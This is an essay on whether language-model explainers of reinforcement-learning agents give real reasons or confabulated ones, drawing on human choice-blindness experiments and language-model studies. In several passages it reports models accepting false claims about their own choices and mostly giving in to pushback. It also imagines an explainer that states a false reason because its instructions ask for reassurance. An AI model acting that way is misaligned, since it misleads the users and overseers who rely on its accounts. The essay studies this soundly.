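# When a language model explains an agent's choices, is it reporting or confabulating?

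## What would it mean for an explainer to report why an agent acted?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from experience which actions bring reward. Training usually produces a neural network that contains no verbal explanation of why it picks one action over another. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply that explanation, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers on the subject. Some recent systems use a large language model as the explainer. The model is separate from the agent, receives some record of what the agent did, and is asked why the agent did it. Its answer nearly always reads well, but this is weak evidence that the answer is accurate, since people also give fluent reasons for choices they never made.

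The agent is the learner and decision-maker. At each time step it observes a state, which is a snapshot of its environment, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that serves as feedback. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state. Often it gives probabilities instead, and *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with an introduction for power engineers, writes π(a | s) for the probability of choosing action a in state s. A trajectory is the running record: state, action, reward, next state and so on. Training pushes the policy towards a high return, which is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, with later rewards counting for less:

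G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

An agent stands in cell 3 of a grid one row high and seven cells long, with a coin in cell 7, at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and reaching the coin gives a reward of 1. Policy A moves toward the coin wherever it is, while policy B always moves right. In this state, both policies move right, reach the coin on the fourth move, and, with γ = 0.9, get a return of 0.9³, or 0.729. An explainer receives the grid and the agent's move and outputs the explanation "It wants the coin."

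The same situation arises in real systems. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated rescue team that includes an engineer. When the engineer heads east from a certain spot, it could be following either of two behaviours: clearing rubble as soon as any turns up, or exploring every room first.

Explainers differ a good deal in what they are given. Zhang and colleagues fit a decision tree that imitates the policy's observed behaviour, without examining the policy's internals. They then prompt a language model with a description of the environment, a note on how to read the tree's rules, some worked examples, and the action together with the rules that led to it. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, give their explainer the user's question, the state, and tools that can run the policy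 itself. Their questions, such as "Why does the model craft a pickaxe instead of a sword?", concern agents in the open-world game Crafter.

The words "instead of a sword" specify an alternative. People who ask why something happened usually have one in mind, as Rachum, Amitai and colleagues note in *BXRL* (2026), and it determines which causes are worth citing. Oxygen helped burn the barn down, but it does not explain why this barn burned and the neighbouring ones did not. On the grid, the question is why the agent moved right rather than left.

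### Reporting and confabulating

"It wants the coin" is roughly right if the policy is A and wrong if it is B, but whether the explanation is right doesn't determine whether it is a report or a confabulation. An explainer that saw only the grid and the move could not tell A from B and would have written the same sentence about either, so if the policy was A, the sentence was true by luck.

An explainer reports why an agent acted when it gives a reason because that reason was a cause of the action, so that a different cause would have led to a different account. Giving a true reason is therefore not enough to count as reporting. An explainer confabulates when, without intending to deceive, it gives a plausible reason that does not depend on what caused the action.

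The idea has a precedent in the philosophy of memory. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) defines a confabulated memory as one that fails to depend on the past experience it seems to recall. In one example, Jane's depression makes her remember every friendly meeting as unfriendly. She meets Jennifer, who does dislike her, and later recalls the dislike correctly. The memory is true, and the meeting helped to cause it, but Jane would have remembered dislike however Jennifer had behaved. An explainer that mentions the coin whenever one is on the grid is in a similar position, because its explanation depends on what is on the grid and not on what caused the policy to act.

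Research on whether language models can describe their own internal states relies on a similar test. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) requires a description to be accurate and also grounded, meaning that it would have changed if the internal state had been different. A model may accurately call itself a transformer simply because it learned the phrase in training. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses Lindsey's criteria, and *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) also requires a causal link between the state and the self-report. Lindsey also rules out cases where the model infers its state from its own earlier outputs, but that condition cannot apply to an outside observer, who can only infer the agent's state. An explainer still needs to be both accurate and grounded. If it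 said "it is hungry" of policy A and "it is tired" of policy B, its accounts could be grounded but inaccurate, because they would vary with the cause without naming it.

Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, treats confabulation as an explanation that isn't grounded in the relevant evidence, rather than defining it by dependence. The two definitions mostly agree, but they can differ when the explainer has good background knowledge. Suppose nineteen out of twenty policies trained on coin grids chase coins. An explainer with that statistic has decent evidence for "it wants the coin", so under the evidence definition its explanation might not count as confabulation, even though it would have said the same of the twentieth policy, which doesn't chase coins. Bernecker similarly objects that a confabulation can be well justified. The dependence definition also has a practical advantage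 for explainers, because anyone who has both policies can replace A with B and see whether the explanation changes.

Bortolotti's paper is most useful for distinguishing confabulation from related behaviours such as lying. People are lying when they give a reason they know is untrue. The closest case for a language model would be an explainer that named the coin as the agent's reason because its instructions called for a reassuring answer, even though its tools had already shown that the policy ignores the coin.

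Bortolotti then imagines three shoppers, each of whom picks the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and says that it was the brightest. Sylvia did choose it because it looked brightest to her, so she reports her reason correctly even though she is wrong about the stockings. Roberto chose it because of its position but gives brightness as the cause, which is confabulation. Swati also chose by position, but she took the question as a request for a good reason and so offered a justification. The same distinctions apply to the grid. An explainer that misreads the picture and says the coin is in cell 6 has made a factual error about the state, but it may still be right that the coin's position drove policy A. "Moving right was the shortest way to the coin" is true and a good justification of what B did, but it has no bearing on why B did it.

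Machine learning researchers usually discuss this in terms of faithfulness, which is how far an explanation matches what drove the decision, and plausibility, which is how convincing it sounds. Nobody observes a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. These proxies can conflict, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) deals with criteria that rank the same explanations differently. Such a conflict could arise if policy A moves right by default when there is no coin. The agent would still move right after the coin was deleted, which makes the coin look irrelevant, but it would turn left if the coin were moved to cell 1, which makes the coin look decisive. Both checks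 are sound, but the first compares the coin with no coin and the second compares it with a coin somewhere else.

### What can count as a cause

"Cause" can mean several things here, and an account may be right about one of them and wrong about another.

The most modest cause an explainer could report is a feature of the state. If the coin's position caused the move, the action depends on that position. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) sets out notation that makes this exact. An intervention sets a variable from outside, rather than relying on cases in which it happened to take that value, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the resulting probability distribution of Y. With the agent in cell 3, P(right | do(coin in cell 1)) is 0 for policy A and 1 for policy B.

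Saying that an agent has learned a goal is a larger claim. "It wants the coin" suggests that the agent would go after the coin in other places too, perhaps on other grids and around obstacles. Policy A might instead head for anything yellow. The explanation would then name the right state feature but the wrong goal. Dazeley et al. (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, doubt that talk of goals fits many agents, since in their view an agent that learns without a model of its environment is essentially learning a habit. Policy B is about as pure a habit as possible. On that view, if Policy A learned without a model, it could also be a habit, triggered in part by the coin's position.

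An explainer could also report the agent's internal computations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses as its benchmark an experiment on the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. When researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, an internal feature for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers had found the features using a more readable network that imitates the original, which leaves some doubt about exactly what they changed. But the new answer came from the original model, which is good evidence that the intermediate step was a cause.

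Šekrst and Geld themselves warn that a description can identify an internal state without explaining what the state does. The network behind policy B might well carry a signal for the coin's position that has no effect on the move. An explainer that read out this signal and wrote "the agent has seen the coin" would identify something real in the network without explaining the action.

Training history is another kind of cause. B moves right because moving right during training led to the coin, which earned a reward. If the coin had been at the left-hand end, training might have produced a policy that always moves left. In that sense the coin does explain what B does, even though B's action doesn't depend on the coin's position. Saying that B "wants the coin" is therefore wrong if it means that B responds to the coin's position, but partly right about B's training. *A Survey of Explainable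 Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which predates Saulières's survey of the same title, puts explanations by state features and explanations by past experience in separate classes. Research is spread very unevenly across the possible targets of explanation. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys and counted 192 papers on explaining whole policies, 105 on single actions, 17 on the learning process, 11 on trajectories, and only 3 on what the agent is trying to achieve, which is the kind of explanation "it wants the coin" most resembles.

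### What evidence each claim needs

How much credit an explainer deserves depends on which claim its evidence supports. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) is an argument about evidence, not an experiment. It concerns language models that account for human decisions, such as choices between gambles, and separates three claims that researchers tend to conflate.

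Decision prediction is the claim that a model captures what people choose, and the evidence for it is accuracy on unseen choices. Rationale generation is the claim that a model produces coherent, believable accounts, and the evidence for it is the judgment of readers or experts. Decision explanation is the claim that an account tracks the structure that produced the decision. Accuracy and believability together cannot establish this claim, because a model that predicts well could be paired with a separate one that writes believable accounts. On the grid, "it wants the coin" and "it always moves right" predict every move equally well as long as the coin stays in cell 7, and a reader may well find the coin account more believable.

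Wang's standard for crediting decision explanation has four parts. A study has to name its target, such as sensitivity to losses or attention to some attribute of the options. It has to show that weaker rivals, such as a narrator that sees the choice and then writes a reason for it, could not pass the same test. The evidence has to suit the target. For loss sensitivity, that might mean gambles that separate a dislike of losses from a general dislike of risk. The credit extends only to the task, population and level of analysis that the study tested. Wang sets no numerical threshold, because a measure suited to one target may be useless for another.

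One objection is that an explanation is good enough if it helps its user. Zhang and colleagues say something close to this about their own explainer. They grant that nothing guarantees its accounts match the policy's actual decision process, but say that in practice an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful. That is fair as long as the coin stays in the same place, but users can't tell from the explanation when it will stop being useful. Someone who believes that B wants the coin will wrongly expect B to turn left the first time the coin is on the left. Another objection is that human accounts of choices are also selective and after the fact, so models deserve no harsher treatment. Wang replies that psychologists don't take human accounts at face value either.

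The same standard applies to policies, though one of Wang's cautions needs rewording. Wang distinguishes faithfulness to a model's own computation from faithfulness to the human process behind the choice. Here the second process is the policy's, and the explainer's written reasoning could show exactly how it arrived at "it wants the coin" while being wrong about the policy. In one respect, policies are much easier to study than people. A saved policy can be run on the same grid with the coin in cell 1 as often as anyone likes, whereas nobody can make a person choose again with one thing changed and no memory of the first time. But it may be harder to name what the explainer should report. Loss sensitivity and attention are terms from a psychology built on decades of work with human subjects, and a trained network may contain nothing that corresponds to them, or to "wants".

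## What do experiments on people who justify choices they never made show?

Psychologists can't rerun a person's choice, so they need another way to test a stated reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) let people choose, then led them to believe they had chosen the option they rejected. If someone then cites a feature that only the rejected option has, that feature cannot have caused the choice. The researchers called the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had identified mistaken reasons by comparing groups, whereas a swap can show that one person's stated reason is mistaken.

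### The card trick

On each trial, the experimenter showed a participant two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. On a swap trial, each photograph hid a second card showing the other face. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the card hidden behind the chosen photograph across the table, covering the photograph itself with a sleeve. About two seconds after losing sight of the faces, the participant picked up the card and had to explain the choice.

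In the experiment, 120 people each saw 15 pairs of faces, for two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked. The experimenter swapped three of the pairs and asked people to explain their choices for those three and for three unaltered pairs. The researchers dropped two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swap trials. Participants noticed 46 of the swaps at the time, or 13%, even though the researchers counted any sign that a participant thought something had gone wrong. People with unlimited time noticed more, but no more than 27% even with the less similar pairs. Overall, the similarity of the faces made no difference to how often people noticed.

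The experimenter then interviewed participants with increasingly pointed questions and revealed the trick at the end. Anyone who said at that point that they had noticed something could pick out the suspicious photographs. These cases brought the total detected to at most 26%. Stopping the interview after the opening question would have added only one case, so the count depends on how persistently the experimenter asks. The experimenter also described the experiment as a hypothetical to people who had shown no suspicion and asked whether they would notice such a swap. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would.

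### Reasons for real and swapped choices

Three raters scored the recorded reasons for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference. The average scores were near the middle of a five-point scale, so it is unlikely that everyone was too bored to say much. Reasons given after a swap were also about as long as the others, with similar amounts of laughter, and people were no more likely to be at a loss for a reason. People did question their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of those reports.

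Comparing the reasons with the photographs was more revealing. In one explanation, the participant gave dark hair as the reason for choosing a woman who was blonde. The woman on the swapped card had dark hair, so this is confabulation, assuming the participant hadn't noticed the swap. In another, the participant cited a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. The woman they had actually chosen was smiling, and Johansson and colleagues call this an unquestionable case of truthful report. That claim is too strong under the definition of reporting used here, because although the participant evidently remembered something about the chosen face, the smile may not have decided the choice. Other reasons, such as "she has a nice face", fit both women, so they don't show whether the participant was reporting or confabulating.

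Raters can miss things, so Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, repeated the face experiment with 80 new people and analysed the wording of their explanations by computer. Participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. After removing those trials, the researchers compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 of real ones. They counted hedges such as "I think", pauses, pronouns, the variety of words and several markers that other researchers have linked to lying. For about half of the explanations, the experimenter had encouraged people to keep talking for up to a minute, in case invention was easier to detect in longer answers.

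In these longer reports, people used slightly more nouns (8.9% of words versus 7.8%) and positive adjectives (4.7% versus 3.7%) when explaining real choices than when explaining swapped ones. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 recordings, and neither is statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers concede that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. But the same word counts differed between men's and women's reports on more than twenty measures, so the method could detect differences in how people talk.

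### Moral and political opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions because people may not care much which of two strangers they called attractive. They asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed replacement statements, two of which reversed the originals. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read some statements aloud and explain their ratings, first restating each position ("so you do agree that…") to prevent misunderstandings.

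Participants noticed 41% of the reversals at once and 47% in total, well above the rate for faces. They were more likely to notice when they had strong views, but they still missed 31% of the reversals where they had chosen an end of the scale. Raters who didn't know the original answers could place the explanations for unnoticed reversals on the nine-point scale. Their placements closely followed the reversed ratings, so participants were arguing for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Those who had originally held stronger views argued more strongly.

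People do not always detect more changes when they care about the subject, though. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered voters' answers on campaign issues during a Swedish general election, and the voters detected no more than 22% of the changes. The two surveys used different tricks, so the gap between their detection rates may have little to do with whether the questions were about morals or politics.

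### Accepted swaps and later preferences

After a swap, people may come to prefer what they wrongly believe they chose. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes a version of the face experiment in which participants went through the same pairs twice. The second time, they picked the face they had originally chosen in 93% of the unaltered pairs but in only 56% of the swapped ones, which is close to chance. When they later rated the faces one at a time, they gave higher ratings to those they had been led to believe they liked. Older experiments on how choosing changes preferences had a statistical weakness, because a choice also reveals what a person already prefers. The swap avoids this problem because it pushes people away from the preference their first choice revealed.

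The political evidence is more mixed. In the Swedish election survey that Johansson, Hall and Chater describe, 10% of participants switched their voting intention from one political bloc to the other, and another 22% became undecided. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least momentarily. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions.

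### Choices between texts

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the swap with written text. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better answer in each pair, a task developers use to train language models on human preferences. After four of these choices, the next page showed only the rejected answer, under a heading that said the worker had selected it, and asked for a justification. The workers detected 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs. When they missed a swap, they wrote about as much as they did for real choices and took about as long.

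Wu then sorted the justifications by which answer they described:

| What the justification followed | Number of swap trials |
|---|---|
| The worker said that the answer was the wrong one | 18 |
| The original answer, which the worker had picked | 69 |
| The swapped answer, which the worker had rejected | 42 |
| Neither, because the wording was too general | 71 |

In one case, a worker chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then swapped in the shorter answer the worker had rejected. The worker praised it for saying that the morning star was the brightest object after the moon and the sun, which the chosen answer didn't say. Clear cases like this make up 42 of the 182 undetected swaps, or 23%. Vague praise such as "Good response. I like it" could follow any choice.

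The 69 justifications that matched the original answer are harder to interpret. Wu sees them as a sign of implicit memory, meaning that workers retained some memory of their first choice without recognising the swap. But workers had just read both answers, and some may have written from memory without reading the new page carefully. Others may have noticed the error and continued anyway. Language models did most of the sorting, and Wu checked their classifications by hand. A second round of model raters moved 13 cases to another category, so the exact split is less certain than the low detection rate.

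Many of the preferences were probably also weak. The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with about half for random picks. Some of that disagreement may reflect taste, but a person who barely preferred one answer has little reason to object when the other one appears.

### Noticing without saying so

All these detection rates depend on people saying that they noticed the swap. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue that people often notice a swap but don't report it, which the researchers call covert detection. They ran the task on a computer, showed the swapped picture for five seconds before people explained their choice, and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise.

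In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and each had eight choices swapped. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then revealed the manipulation and asked participants to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet showing every pair. Participants identified 115 of 138 swaps that they had not reported, and they rarely marked an unaltered pair. Their pupils had also widened during the unreported swaps. Ten people had never objected during the task, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others who had sometimes kept quiet thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had made a mistake.

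The second experiment used black-and-white faces, like the 2005 study, and its results were less clear. Its 23 participants reported 60% of the swaps but later identified only 20 of the 68 they had not reported. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed about two-thirds of the unreported swaps. That estimate comes mostly from the colour photographs, and for faces alone it would be 29%.

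Marking a pair afterwards doesn't prove that someone noticed the swap when it happened. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that once people know about the trick, they can remember which picture they had to explain, see that they prefer the other one, and work out that the program must have switched them. The pupil results don't settle the matter either, because in the face experiment pupils widened even on swaps that people neither reported nor identified later. Those people may have noticed and then forgotten, or the eye may respond to a mismatch that the person never becomes aware of.

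The studies are also hard to compare because they count detection differently. Grassi and colleagues count a clear reference to the original choice as detection, even if the person never says that anything is wrong. Wu does not count such references. If all 69 of Wu's justifications that followed the original answer met the looser standard, Wu's detection rate would rise from 9% to 44%.

People have ordinary reasons to stay silent. Objecting to a card that an experimenter has just handed over comes close to accusing the experimenter of cheating. If the trick is done well, people also have good reason to doubt their own memory, because cards don't normally change on the way across a table. In the moral survey, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tried to reduce this pressure by telling participants that they had no political agenda and would not judge anyone's answers. Misreading a form is also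 an easy mistake to admit. The researchers also doubt that participants who seemed surprised and curious when they learned of the trick had known all along. Wu's workers had no experimenter in front of them to offend, although they may still have trusted the website.

People are also more likely to notice a swap when they care more about the choice. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people reported more swaps when they had felt confident in their choice. With faces, they reported fewer swaps when the two women had similar attractiveness ratings. This is compatible with the 2005 result, which was about how alike the faces looked, because two women can look quite different and be equally attractive. Grassi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands detected about 85% of the swaps. But weak preferences can't fully explain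 why people miss swaps, because many people missed reversals of their most extreme moral ratings.

*The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted because they had reached it through the wrong action. An objection therefore doesn't always show that someone remembers what they wanted.

Covert detection changes how the reasons should be classified. Eight of the ten people who never objected in the first of Grassi and colleagues' experiments said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. If they knew they hadn't picked it, they were playing along with what they took to be the task and offering a justification, as Bortolotti's shopper Swati did, rather than confabulating. But their reasons still didn't describe what had caused their choices. Covert detection therefore weakens the claim that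 people don't know what they chose, but it does little to help a listener, who would have to tell real reasons from both knowingly invented ones and sincere mistakes.

### Ignorance of oneself or a change of mind

Philosophers dispute whether someone who really misses the swap fails to know their own mind. Grassi and colleagues discuss a proposal by Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett that people who accept a swap may have changed their choice without realising it. On this view, a woman who picked one face and now praises the earrings on the other may be right about which face she currently prefers, though she doesn't know that her preference has changed.

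The later choices between faces give this idea some support, since people often picked the face they had been led to believe they had chosen. Grassi and colleagues also accept that people change their minds, but they think people are usually aware of it. Some of their participants said that the pictures were much alike and then explained why the new one was acceptable, which Grassi and colleagues consider closer to indifference than to ignorance.

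If the woman has changed her mind, she may be right about what she likes now, but her explanation of the earlier choice is still wrong. The face she chose didn't have those earrings, so they can't be why she chose it, even if they become a good reason for her next choice.

The face experiments also suggest that people may invent reasons for real choices in the same way as for swapped ones, since both kinds of reasons sounded just alike. Johansson and colleagues mention this in their 2005 paper as a radical reading, on which confabulation would be normal and truthful reporting would need special proof. The similarity alone can't establish this, because a person may remember what decided a real choice and, after a swap, put together a substitute that sounds equally natural. Nobody had an independent record of what caused the choices on unaltered trials, so the experiments can't show how many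 of those reasons were true.

In the face experiments, the reasons people gave for undetected swaps did not differ from their reasons for real choices in fluency, detail or expressed confidence. Confidence may be more informative in other settings, because participants in the Argentine political study were less confident about swapped answers even when they hadn't detected the change. Researchers could identify the clearest cases of invention because they had kept both options and knew which one the person had picked. Without that record, a listener could not have known that the speaker had turned down the dark-haired woman.

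## Does this evidence apply to an observer that made no choice?

A person who picks up the wrong photograph chose between the two faces a few seconds earlier and may still remember which one they preferred. An explainer that reads "the agent moved left" has no memory of a different move to check this against, because it made no move itself. It therefore can't miss a swap the way people do, by failing to use something they knew. The human experiments may still apply to explainers, but only if people base their reasons on information that an outsider also has.

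### The memory an explainer lacks

Vogel's (2024) doctoral thesis, *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, divides the detection of a swap into two parts. Monitoring systems in the brain produce an error signal when an outcome differs from what the person intended. The person's reasoning then weighs that signal against their other beliefs, including how far they trust the experiment. The belief that photographs don't change by themselves can outweigh a faint signal. Forgetting is unlikely to explain every missed swap, because people's recognition memory was 84% accurate after the task in one study Vogel reviews.

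An explainer has only the reasoning part. Suppose policy A is in cell 3 with the coin in cell 7, and someone changes the recorded move from right to left. The explainer could notice that the next state puts the agent in cell 4, that the agent went right all the other times it was in cell 3, or that moving away from the coin makes little sense. In each case, the explainer notices a conflict with something else it has read or believes, because it can't compare the false move with the real one. If the record contains a single state and the false move looks reasonable, even a careful explainer will miss the change.

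A miss therefore means something different for an explainer. A person who praises the wrong face is mistaken about their own recent choice, but an explainer that gives a sensible reason for a move the agent never made may have reasoned well from a false record. Its explanation of the agent's policy is still wrong. But to show that the explainer confabulates in general, a researcher would also need evidence that its accounts of real moves don't depend on what caused those moves.

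### Actors and observers

The main argument for applying the human evidence predates the swap experiments. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices, and that when asked for a reason, they consult their beliefs about what usually causes such behaviour. In their experiment with identical stockings, on which Bortolotti's three shoppers are based, people took the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet none mentioned its position. They cited supposed differences between the stockings, which people generally expect to matter to a shopper.

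If people base their explanations on such general beliefs, someone who wasn't there should give much the same reasons. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study that tested this. People read a job application and rated the applicant on qualities such as likeability and intelligence. Different readers received different versions of the application, so the researchers could work out how much each detail, such as a spilled cup of coffee, affected the ratings. The readers also estimated each detail's effect on them. Another group never saw the application and guessed how such details would influence someone. Their guesses closely resembled the readers' own reports, and for most of the ratings neither matched the real effects. Both groups did well on the intelligence ratings, where common beliefs about what makes a person seem clever happened to be right.

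People don't have a reason ready for everything they do. Vogel recalls an older finding by the psychologist George Miller, who asked people a factual question, such as their mother's name, and then asked how they had arrived at the answer. They generally said it had just come to them. People may offer reasons most readily when they have a theory that fits the case. A language model will almost always have a theory, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about why people and animals act.

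Agreement between actors and observers can't by itself show that the actors lack access to their reasons. Both groups may agree because both are right, as they were about intelligence. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that participants may respond to cues about what the experimenter expects. Psychologists sometimes check for this by describing an experiment to outsiders and asking how they would respond. If the outsiders' answers match the participants', the participants may have been responding to those expectations, which is another possible explanation for the match that Nisbett and Wilson relied on. Other critics reanalysed the job application study and found evidence that its readers had some access to what had influenced them.

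These objections concern the people who read the file and made the ratings, but an explainer's position is much closer to that of the observers, who had only general beliefs to go on. If the critics are right that people have some access to their own reasons, then a person explaining their own choice differs more from an explainer than Nisbett and Wilson's account implies. An explainer can have better evidence than the observers had, such as a long record of the agent's behaviour or a tool that runs the policy. Without such evidence, an explainer that has seen only one move has to guess from general beliefs, as the observers did.

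### Evidence from brain imaging

Vogel looked for the same overlap in the brain. Fifty-seven people chose between faces while lying in a scanner and silently explained each choice when they saw the result. Brain activity was higher when they explained undetected swaps than when they explained real choices, both in a network that people use to work out what others are thinking and in areas linked to checking memories and to effortful control.

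No brain area was more active when people explained their real choices than when they explained swapped ones. Vogel takes this as evidence against a special faculty for looking up one's own reasons, since such a faculty should have been most active when there was a real reason to find. On this view, people interpret themselves much as they interpret others, and a swap makes this harder.

Vogel rightly calls this interpretation tentative. The comparison reveals only differences between the two conditions, so it would miss a faculty that was equally active in both. For example, people might also search for their real reasons after a swap, without finding them. A swap also gives people false information, and Vogel suggests that the extra activity may come from a conflict between a true memory of the choice and a false belief about it. People took longer to respond after undetected swaps, which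 fits this suggestion. An explainer would have no such conflict, because it has no true memory of the choice to contradict the record. A language model also lacks this brain network, so the scans support the comparison with explainers only indirectly, by making Nisbett and Wilson's account of people more likely.

### Language models and their own choices

Researchers can edit a language model's record of its own choice, or tell it that another model made the choice. Wu tried the first kind of test on fifteen models. Each model read 200 pairs of AI answers, picked the better answer in each pair and gave a reason. The experimenter then replied as if the model had picked the other one: "Great, so you preferred Response A." The model's real choice and its reasoning remained in the conversation. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1%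 to 33% of the time.

The models did much better than Wu's human workers, but their task was much easier because they could look up what they had chosen. Wu therefore ran another version in which the model had first given only a bare label, such as "B", with no reasoning. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in another model, and six remained almost perfect. In the abstract, Wu describes acceptance rising from near zero to over 50%, which fits DeepSeek-R1 but not the group as a whole.

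Wu concludes that some models detect the false statement by matching it against the text of their earlier reasoning. That is plausible for the models that got worse. But the label alone was enough to contradict the experimenter, so those models either overlooked the label or deferred to the experimenter. They may have deferred, because models often did so in a separate condition, where the experimenter named the model's choice correctly, said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. A language model may therefore go along with a false statement even when it notices the error, much as people hesitate to contradict an experimenter.

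In a swap trial, the false action replaces the real one in the record, so the explainer doesn't even have the label. Wu's near-perfect models succeeded by consulting a record that such an explainer wouldn't have.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asks whether a model that reports an earlier choice ever made one. The experiment gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then contained the same text, and the text determines the model's internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. When the models were later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

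The models reliably recalled a choice that did exist. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. In another version, Shkolnikov let a model pick an option at random and added the pick to the conversation, and the model then stuck with it about 99% of the time. Shkolnikov also reports, without figures, that the models explained whichever choice was in the text. If the prompt had also supplied a reason, such as that the option was even-numbered, the models repeated it.

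The supplied reason shows that a model can repeat a reason it has read, even one that played no part in the choice. The experimenter picked option 8, and the prompt added that it was picked because it was even. For the other choices, a model explaining itself was in much the same position as an outsider, because it saw the choice in the text and wrote a reason to fit. An explainer that reads a policy's record also usually sees the action without a reason.

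Telling a model that an answer is its own can still change how the model treats it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, another open model. They asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it a chance to change its answer, sometimes after advice that they said came from another model. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. When the researchers said that the first answer had come from a different model, this difference disappeared (31.3% hidden, 33.2% shown).

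This suggests that an explainer might do better than a person in one way, because it has no choice of its own to defend. It should call a policy's move odd more readily than its own answer. But the experiment measured changes in the model's answers, not explanations. Once an explainer has said why the agent moved, it could also start to defend that explanation as its own answer.

Kumaran and colleagues also ran a test that resembles a swap. The model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these replaced answers, compared with 8.8% of its own answers. Its original answer was no longer in the text, but it could still catch the error by checking the numbers, so the correction doesn't show that it noticed the replacement. The task also had an obvious right answer, while a policy's action often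 has none. On the grid, some policies move left, away from the coin, even though that looks like a mistake.

### Can a chooser name its reason better than a judge?

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) contains the nearest language-model equivalent to Nisbett and Wilson's comparison. Freedman and Toni gave four families of models choices between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For the drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model chose an option and named the attribute that mattered most. In a fresh conversation, the same model scored how decisive each attribute was, without being asked to choose. Freedman and Toni call this second version a judge.

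To estimate what really drove the choices, they fitted a statistical model to 400 decision problems and tested it on 100 others. If p is the probability of choosing option A, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the difference between A and B on attribute i, measured in steps from low to high, and βᵢ is the attribute's weight, inferred from the choices. The product βᵢdᵢ is the attribute's contribution, and the driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the predicted choice. Suppose A beats B by two steps on safety (weight 0.5), and B beats A by one step on efficacy (weight 1.2). If the other attributes are equal and β₀ is 0, safety contributes 1.0 towards A and efficacy contributes 1.2 towards B. The predicted choice is B and the driver is efficacy, even though the options differ more on safety.

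The fitted model predicted 80.4% of new choices, so the language models were choosing fairly consistently. The attribute they named matched the estimated driver 61.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the judge's top attribute. A random pick from four attributes would match about a quarter of the time, or more often if it came only from attributes that favoured the chosen option. The stated reasons were therefore informative, but making the choice gave the language models no overall advantage over the judge in naming the driver.

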